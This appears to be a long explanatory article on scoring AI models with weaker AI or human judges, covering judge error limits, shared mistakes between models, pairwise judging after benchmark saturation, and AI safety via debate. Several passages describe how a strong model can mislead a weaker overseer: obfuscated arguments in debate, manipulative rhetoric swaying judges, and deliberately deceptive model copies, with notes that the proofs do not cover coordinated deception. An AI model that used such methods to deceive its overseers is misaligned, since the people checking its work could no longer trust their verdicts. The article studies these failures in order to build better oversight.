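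The theorem assumes that the judge makes at least as many errors in its verdicts as the model makes in its answers. This assumption is natural when judging an answer is as hard as producing one, as on a yes/no test or Kruger and Dunning's grammar test. The assumption may fail when the judge can run a program or follow a proof that it could not have written, or when it compares two models' whole transcripts. The limit rises from 2 to 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

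The limit can also apply when judging is easy, if the behavior the evaluator is looking for is rare. Suppose a model responds safely 99.9% of the time and a judge classifies 99% of responses correctly. The judge makes ten times as many errors as the model, so the theorem applies. Even if the judge catches every unsafe response, the multiplier is only 1.1.

The theorem assumes that experts check a random sample, so the evaluator can do much better by choosing which responses they read. Out of 100,000 responses, this judge would flag the 100 unsafe ones and 1,000 safe ones. Experts who read those 1,100 would find every unsafe response. They would still have to sample the other 98,900 to learn whether the judge had missed any.

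Later work also collects expert or human verdicts more selectively. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) chooses which pairs of models people should compare as the results come in, and uses a judge's predictions to reduce the uncertainty in the ranking. Dorner and colleagues tried something simpler, treating each MMLU subject separately. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude, the multiplier varied between subjects but never exceeded 2.

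Another approach is to correct for the judge's known error rates. If the judge accepts right answers at rate h and wrong ones at rate f, the evaluator can recover the true score from the share of answers it accepts:

true score = (share accepted − f) / (h − f)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into the estimate instead of treating the judge's verdicts as the truth. But the rates depend on which model the judge is marking. In the yes/no example with independent errors, h is 70% and f is 30%. When the models share the judge's mistakes, f is 100%, because the judge accepts every wrong answer. An evaluator who applied the independent rates to the scores of 90% and 80% would calculate true scores of 150% and 125%. Those impossible results would reveal the error, but if the models shared fewer of the judge's mistakes, the estimates could be wrong and still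 look plausible.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare corrections of this kind with prediction-powered inference and derive the conditions under which the second is more precise. Both methods still need some true labels to measure the judge's errors.

### How similar models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. To measure how similar their mistakes are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement expected by chance:

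similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that each get 90% of yes/no questions right would agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

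Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65).

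An evaluator can avoid having a model judge related models by choosing a judge from another company, but that helps less as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for company and architecture. They also found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

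Newer models still make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with a known answer. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula in Sorkin's work on teams, the three provide as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

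Weaker judges' mistakes were more independent. The errors of five small open models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding the five to a panel of six leading models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok, because the small models were right only about two thirds of the time.

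A larger capability gap thus makes a judge less accurate, but it may also make the judge's errors less like those of the model it is marking. The 60% judge in Dorner and colleagues' simulation shows that the second effect could outweigh the first when ranking models. But Hossain and colleagues measured errors in choosing between responses, not in answering questions, so they did not test this directly.

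Some apparent shared errors may be faults in the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of AI judge. The data could not show whether the judges had learned the same mistakes, read the marking instructions too literally, or merely differed from human raters who disagreed with one another.

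### Judges that cannot solve the task

A judge that reads an answer before giving a verdict may notice a mistake it would have made itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much this helps. They had a model plant errors in good answers, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A small model then tried to repair each answer, once with a hint about the error and once without. The researchers kept the cases where only the repair with the hint fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose the better of the two.

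Gemini chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error without a hint, and 72.2% of the time when it could repair it only with one. It therefore recognised many corrections that it could not have made alone, but it was less reliable on the items where an evaluator would most need help. Part of the drop may be because some errors are hard for any judge to spot.

The researchers also tried real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. The version that addressed the complaint won only 34% to 54% of the time when a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the comparison. This result is much less certain than the one for planted errors, because the automatic check of which version solved the problem agreed poorly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

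Some evaluators make the judge solve the task first and then accept only answers that match its solution. This prevents persuasive wrong answers from influencing the judge, but it makes judging a task as hard as solving it. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this method on small programming tasks, using a search that repeatedly kept the candidate programs the evaluator scored highest. On a task that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had solved correctly, no faulty program got a high score. On another, the judge's own solution failed one of three hidden tests, and faulty programs got high scores more often than under ordinary judging (50 and 75 out of 96 in two runs, up from 37 and 41). In one run, the final programs passed the same share of the hidden tests as the judge's solution.

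Gozel found that a judge's results from a few attempts at a task predicted where the method would work. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the first task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in only one. A judge's overall capability may therefore be a poor predictor of its reliability on a particular task. However, four tasks with three attempts each are too few to estimate how often a smaller judge does better.

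### Scoring models without an answer key

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid asking the judge which answer is right. Instead, a small model predicts what one model will answer, first without help and then after seeing another model's answer. The second model earns a score for improving the prediction:

log P(first model's answer, given the second's) − log P(first model's answer)

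An informative answer usually helps more than an evasive or deceptive one in predicting what other models will say. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no model can gain by being the only one to answer dishonestly.

One test of the method used copies of the same model, some of which had instructions to deceive. A predictor with 135 million parameters could distinguish honest from deceptive copies more than 100 times its size, and did better as the difference in size grew. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. In another test, a predictor with 7 billion parameters gave higher average scores to larger versions of Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters.

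This is evidence that a much weaker judge can provide useful comparisons without true labels, so the limit on saving expert checks does not apply to every kind of evaluation. But the method rewards models for reporting what they believe, even if they are mistaken. If all the models sincerely make the same mistake, their answers still predict one another. The proof also does not cover models that coordinate their deception.

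Evaluators can find some mistakes without an answer key by looking for contradictions. A model that accepts both a statement and its negation must be wrong about one of them, even if the evaluator does not know which. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this method fails when models share a false belief and apply it consistently, because their answers then contain no contradiction.

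## Earlier models comparing the work of later ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Once two models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer show which is better. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, calls a benchmark saturated when the best models approach the highest achievable score and no longer differ statistically. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), by members of the group, reports that nearly half of the benchmarks studied were saturated, and that keeping the questions private made no difference. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was extremely hard for AI in early 2024 and close to saturation about a year later, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

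Two models that both solve a problem may still solve it differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (Hamada, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an older model can read two correct solutions and tell which came from the more capable model. The judges were often weaker than the models they judged. In the cybersecurity tasks for early 2026, all eight new models had a higher estimated capability than the judge, a model from late 2025.

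### Capability near the top of the scale

Hamada and colleagues measured capability with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the capability of each model from the same set of answers. It gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's capability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the chance of guessing right.

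On 100 questions with difficulty b = 0, discrimination a = 1 and no guessing, a model with capability θ = 0 gets 50 right and one with θ = 1 gets 73. Models with θ = 4 and θ = 5 are just as far apart in capability, but they get 98 and 99. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the same S-shaped curve for whole benchmarks, where scores track capability only in the middle of the curve.

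### From preferences to predictions

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release, with seven or eight in each group. For each group of new models, the previous group were the references. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest references all answered it correctly. The researchers used the remaining, harder questions to measure every model's θ, and did not show them to the judge.

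The judge, one of the three strongest references, compared solutions to at most 100 saturated questions in each of science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. All the solutions were correct, so it could not just count wrong answers. It read two transcripts of the same task, including the models' reasoning and commands, and had to pick the one from the more capable model. It judged each pair in both orders.

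To turn these preferences into a prediction, Hamada and colleagues assumed that

log odds of preferring one model to another = k × (difference in θ)

The judge's sensitivity, k, was estimated from comparisons between reference models whose capability, θ, was already known. Suppose k is 1.5 and the judge prefers a new model to a reference with θ = 1 in 75 out of 100 comparisons. The log odds are ln(75/25) = 1.1, so the new model is about 1.1/1.5 = 0.7 above the reference, at θ = 1.7. The final prediction is a weighted average of these estimates over all references and benchmarks.

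The method drops any benchmark on which the judge tends to prefer the weaker references. This protects against judges that consistently prefer worse work, like the students who felt they learned more from the smoother lecture. But it works only if good solutions by new models differ from poor ones in the same way that the stronger references' solutions differed from the weaker references' solutions.

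### Comparing solutions and rating them singly

The main results cover 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026. The table gives the average squared error in predicting θ. The baseline predicts that every new model will be exactly as capable as the average reference. For absolute scoring, the judge read one solution at a time and rated, from 1 to 10, the capability of the model that wrote it.

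| Domain | Baseline | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the baseline's error by a factor of 5.3, although the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. It cost $55–105 for each half-year of models, compared with $2–7 for absolute scoring.

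Ratings did worse because two solutions that differ slightly in quality can get the same grade, as with the wine judges' medals. On one physics question, two models correctly gave the possible energies of a simple quantum system, the weaker by recalling the result and the stronger by deriving it. The judge rated both solutions 6 out of 10, but when it saw them together, it chose the stronger model's solution in both orders, citing the derivation.

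The derivation wrongly stated that the squares of 1 and −1 add up to 1, and the judge missed this in all four of its verdicts. It had responded to the presence of a derivation without checking it properly. The presence of a derivation can still be useful evidence of capability if more capable models tend to write more of them.

Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better*, used tests with known answers to compare two ways of ranking models: having a judge mark each answer right or wrong, and having it compare two models' answers. On factual questions, a weak judge put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order when it marked answers and 20% when it compared them. With a strong judge, the two methods gave similar results. In about 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges then relied on superficial features. Even so, rankings based only on those comparisons had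 a correlation of 0.68 with the true ranking, against 0.8 for rankings based on all comparisons.

The 5.3-fold improvement makes pairwise judging look better than it is, because the baseline ignores progress. Based on Hamada and colleagues' overall capability estimates, a forecaster who expected coding capability to rise as much as it had in the previous half-year would have had an error of about 0.14 for the early-2026 models, close to the judge's 0.11. The late-2025 coding models provide better evidence because they differed so much in capability. Predicting their exact average for every model would have given an error of about 0.6, so the judge must have distinguished individual models to achieve an error of 0.17.

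### Which parts of a solution mattered

The useful information was spread through the transcripts. Removing the first, middle or last third usually made little difference. In coding, any single third was enough to beat the baseline, but in cybersecurity only the final third was. Much of the information was in the models' reasoning and tool use, and hiding the reasoning made predictions noticeably worse.

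Coding and cybersecurity tasks take many steps, so two successful attempts can look very different. Solutions to these tasks predicted capability in science and mathematics about as well as solutions in those subjects did, but science and mathematics solutions predicted capability in coding and cybersecurity less well than solutions in those fields did.

Short answers were much less informative once every model could answer correctly. The main definition of saturation allowed weaker models to fail some questions, so Hamada and colleagues repeated the analysis using only questions that every reference model and every new model had answered correctly. Pairwise judging's error rose from 19% to 49% of the error from assuming no progress. It remained low in coding, at 19%, but was 118% in science, where the judge's comparisons were no better than assuming no progress.

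### The first reasoning models

The researchers also ran the science and mathematics tests for each half-year from early 2024 to early 2026. Pairwise judging did not beat the baseline in four of these ten tests. Its error matched the baseline's in mathematics for early 2024 and in science for late 2024, possibly because the judges' preferences were too uninformative to use, in which case the method falls back on the references' average. In mathematics for early 2026, pairwise judging had a somewhat higher error than the baseline (0.57 against 0.41).

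The largest failure was in mathematics for early 2025, with an average squared error of 3.97 against 3.41. Five of the eight new models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while none of the reference models were. The judge underestimated these five by between 2.1 and 3.0 units of θ. Their average squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the other three new models. If a model's ability is underestimated by 2.5 units, then on questions with a = 1 and no guessing, a model predicted to get half right would actually get 92% right.

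Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, but the reduction could be due to chance. The error was still far higher than for the other models, so the long reasoning was not the whole problem. Hamada and colleagues conclude that the relationship between how a model's solutions look and how capable it is had changed. Comparisons among the reference models could not have revealed this, because none of them was a reasoning model.

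A capability gap alone does not seem to explain the failure. In the main tests, the error did not increase as new models exceeded the strongest reference by a wider margin. In science, predictions were worse for models two half-years away from the references than for models one half-year away (0.59 against 0.14), whether the judged models were newer or older than the references. The error therefore seems to depend more on how much a model differs from the references than on how much better it is, although each group has only eight models.

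More data did not reliably improve predictions either. In mathematics for early 2026, predictions got worse as the judge compared more solutions, as one would expect if each comparison repeated the same bias.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in models trained specifically to judge. They gave each judge one right and one wrong answer by the same model, asked which was better, and checked the verdict against the question's known answer. Judges trained on answers by older, weaker models did worse on answers by newer, stronger ones in every combination of judge and training method tested on competition mathematics.

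At least part of the drop came from the judges' unfamiliarity with the newer models' answers, because judges trained on those answers did better at judging them, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The retrained judges also remained about as good at judging the older models. Some of the drop could still be due to stronger models making subtler mistakes.

Developers often hide the reasoning of their most advanced models from evaluators. Hamada and colleagues tested six such models on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and hid the reasoning of all the other models too. Pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six, to varying degrees, and no other method did significantly better than the baseline. This is encouraging, but the test covered only coding, where pairwise judging works best, and the only baseline was one that assumes no progress.

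### Human votes as the standard

Many everyday requests, such as drafting an email, have no answer key to check a judge against, so evaluators often use human votes instead. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user submits a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The company had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 of these contests between nine AI systems. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance but dropped a sixth judge after seeing some results. Most of the judges were newer than the systems they compared, so the study tests the judges' agreement with voters but provides little evidence about judging more capable systems.

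The choice of judge strongly affected the ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the voters' ranking and 0 means no relation, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.89, the larger Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.17. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its low score.

Han and Kim also asked how many verdicts it takes to identify the voters' favourite at least 95% of the time in the 23 pairs of systems where voters had a clear preference. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 pairs, whereas eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Sonnet failed to reach 95% on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16, even with the largest available samples of up to 100 verdicts.

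If a judge prefers the voters' favourite in two thirds of contests, a majority of its verdicts will pick that favourite in about 95% of samples of 25 contests. If the judge prefers it in only 45% of contests, collecting more verdicts makes the wrong result more likely, as adding novices did with look-alike fingerprints. The evaluator then needs a different judge.

An evaluator without votes might check one judge against another from a different company. Han and Kim found that requiring Luna to agree with Haiku or Flash-Lite removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not help, because they were wrong about the same pair.

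A judge that disagrees with voters may still be right about quality. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but did not test this. Judges may also disagree with voters because they favor their own answers. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do.

Collecting more votes averages out individual whims, but not a taste that most voters share, such as lay readers' preference for a language model's legal advice. Votes are therefore good evidence of what users like, and reasonable evidence of quality when users can check the answer themselves, for example by running a program. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking based on factual accuracy as well as votes.

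Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that human ratings become less useful as AI systems overtake people. In 1970, grandmasters could have ranked chess programs by grading their moves. Once the programs were stronger than the grandmasters, a move that looked wrong to a grandmaster might be the best one. Chess programs can still be ranked because they play each other, but most work has no such contest.

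### A tournament of arguments

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, had models debate exam questions. One model defended the official answer and the other argued for an alternative of its own. A judge that was not given the official answer decided which had argued better. Seven judges each ran a separate tournament between the same four models, in which every model took part in 300 debates over 50 questions. The table shows how many debates each model won under three of the judges.

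| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 233 | 192 | 114 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 |

Six of the seven judges ranked the four models in the same order, which matches the models' accuracy when they answered the questions directly (70%, 62%, 38% and 34%). Llama 3.1 8B, which answered only 50% correctly, ranked the two models stronger than itself above the two weaker ones. Its verdicts separated the four models less clearly than GPT-4o mini's did, just as a weaker chess program shows smaller differences between players. It gave the top model five more wins than the second, a gap that could easily be chance.

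Only Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, did not separate the debaters. It repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format, and when that happened, the software awarded the debate to the side defending the official answer. Each of the four debaters defended that answer equally often, so they all finished with about 150 wins. This result doesn't show how well such a weak model could compare arguments if it followed the instructions.

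Cao and Zhao used the official answers to assign the sides, but told the judges to consider only the quality of the arguments. The ranking counts wins on both sides, so a model gets as much credit for persuading the judge of a wrong answer as of a right one.

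## Debates between strong models before weaker judges

Cao and Zhao used debates to find out which model argues best, but the original purpose of AI debate was to help a judge settle questions it could not answer alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two copies of a strong system argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, and that developers train both to win. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

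### Checking an answer and finding one

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. No published method lets an ordinary computer quickly factorise every thousand-digit number, but the same computer can multiply two proposed factors in an instant. In complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems need, the class P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and the class NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. Here "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A judge who reads one system's finished answers can supervise tasks in NP, but must be able to check the whole answer.

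Irving and colleagues show that a judge can check harder claims with the help of a second system. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Alice must also give a count for each half, say 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100, and the judge checks that these add up to 26. The second system, Bob, objects to the count of 11, so Alice has to split that range too. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number, such as 91, which Alice says is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. For the primes up to a billion, the debate takes at most 30 splits, and the judge still tests only one number.

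In general, Alice wins a debate if there is an opening statement for which, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement that persuades the judge, and so on:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here ∃ means "there is a statement", ∀ means "for every statement", and H is the judge's verdict. If both sides play perfectly and longer questions can have longer debates, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score after two strong players finish the game.

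In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels of a handwritten digit, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. They then had two programs take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, even though its opponent could pick the most convincing of nine wrong digits. Both programs saw the whole image and neither could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested debaters that had more information than the judge, rather than better reasoning.

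### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew which count was wrong, but a debater may know that an argument contains an error without being able to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example that they credit to a 2020 post by Beth Barnes. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice then divides the numbers up to the square root of her number into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which. If Bob picks one at random, nine times out of ten it will be true and Alice can defend it.

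This is the obfuscated-argument problem, which also arose in early experiments with debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computing. However, the debaters have to write out their entire argument in steps a person could check.

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, avoids this by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She receives a reward if she is right about the direction and a penalty if she is wrong, both proportional to Bob's error.

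In the factoring example, Bob can be certain that one of the ten claims is false while giving each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer profits from an error that neither of them can find.

However, Bob can use the same strategy against a correct argument. If Alice's proof needs all 100 of its steps, Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being true and still insist that one of them is wrong. The judge cannot distinguish this from the factoring example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if the argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim had a probability of at most ε of being reversed, the conclusion would change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number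 ρ. The value of ρ is 100 for the 100-step proof and 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do.

Even with a stable argument, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting, which is 1/4,096 when ρ = 4 and d = 5. Bob's probabilities have to be accurate enough to keep a dishonest Alice's reward below that. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the method rejects the claim. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability because the main theorem was false under the original one.

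### Experiments in which debaters knew more

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge could see everything relevant. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

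Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage also shrank when the judge could read the text. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passages. That is useful, but it does not show that a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

Rebuttal, on which the theory of debate depends, also seems to have contributed little. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two advisers argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge was nearly as accurate as after a real debate, so hearing a case for each side may have been enough.

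### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text on 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

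Participants first chose the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The researchers recruited about equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. This let them count both the mistakes a debate corrected and those it caused.

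Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). The improvement was statistically significant, but the low starting point accounts for some of it, because accuracy would have risen to about 50% if people had ignored the debate and guessed. Guessers would also get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time. A score of 57.6% in a choice between two options corresponds to a d' of only about 0.3.

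Another group was asked about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. Its accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before, but not significantly better than guessing.

People who could question one copy of the model as an adviser did not become more accurate. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their confidence rose. The adviser defended the false statement as often as the true one, so anyone who always believed it would have been right half the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise reports that models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. The difference in final accuracy between the debate and adviser groups could be due to chance, although the groups started at different levels.

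Rhetoric can sway judges even when they hear both sides. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved people's verdicts towards whichever side used it.

Judges in Carro's study were right more often when they were more confident. Of those who judged a statement after reading a debate about it, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. An evaluator can therefore use confidence to decide which verdicts to trust more, but setting aside the less confident ones leaves many questions undecided. At a confidence threshold of 85%, accuracy was 75%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained.

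### Juries of people

Carro and colleagues also simulated votes by small groups, using answers they had already collected from individuals. With a simple vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people. Individuals were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so most of the improvement came from the debates and only a few points from the voting.

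Discussing a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. When two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, each defending one side, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change.

### Model judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. The table shows the accuracy of six of these models before and after reading a debate.

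| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant, although the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 came close (p = 0.068). Most of these judges probably knew the facts from their training, so a debate could mislead them on many questions but correct them on only a few.

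To create more errors, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

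The study is also weak evidence about large capability gaps. Carro and colleagues chose judges that scored below Claude Opus 4.5 on public benchmarks, but the gap was narrow for the commercial models. The gap was presumably largest for the human judges, who benefited from the debates, but people differ from models in much more than capability. The questions required specialised knowledge rather than long reasoning, so the study does not show whether a judge that can learn an unfamiliar fact from a debate could also follow a proof or a complex plan. No outside expert checked the statements.

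Juries of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than juries of three, as one would expect of judges that share their errors. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Copies of the same model tended to follow the majority. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority after the debate abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels of seven, with each judge drawn at random from five models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so the improvement may not come from using different models.

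### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler kind of debate on tasks with definite answers. The tasks were programming problems and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual reasoning. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

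The table shows how much the judge's score changed compared with consultancy, which had no critic. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the solution itself when it reached a correct verdict after a debate.

| Task | Strong model (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Change in score | Judge checked the solution |
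|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 91% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairs, including the one with the widest capability gap. (With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B's judge was 7.3 points.) In those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right ones as before. The judges had therefore become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter.

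Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for this. The critic has to be better than the judge at recognising whether a solution is right, and the judge has to check the critic's points. For example, if the critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can trace that input through the code. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. Having a critic also seems to have discouraged checking. Without one, gpt-oss-20B worked through 67–82% of the solutions it judged correctly, compared with only 16–31% with one.

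Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more, because both held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two. The successful pairs also had the more capable models, so a judge may need a minimum level of ability to use a critic.

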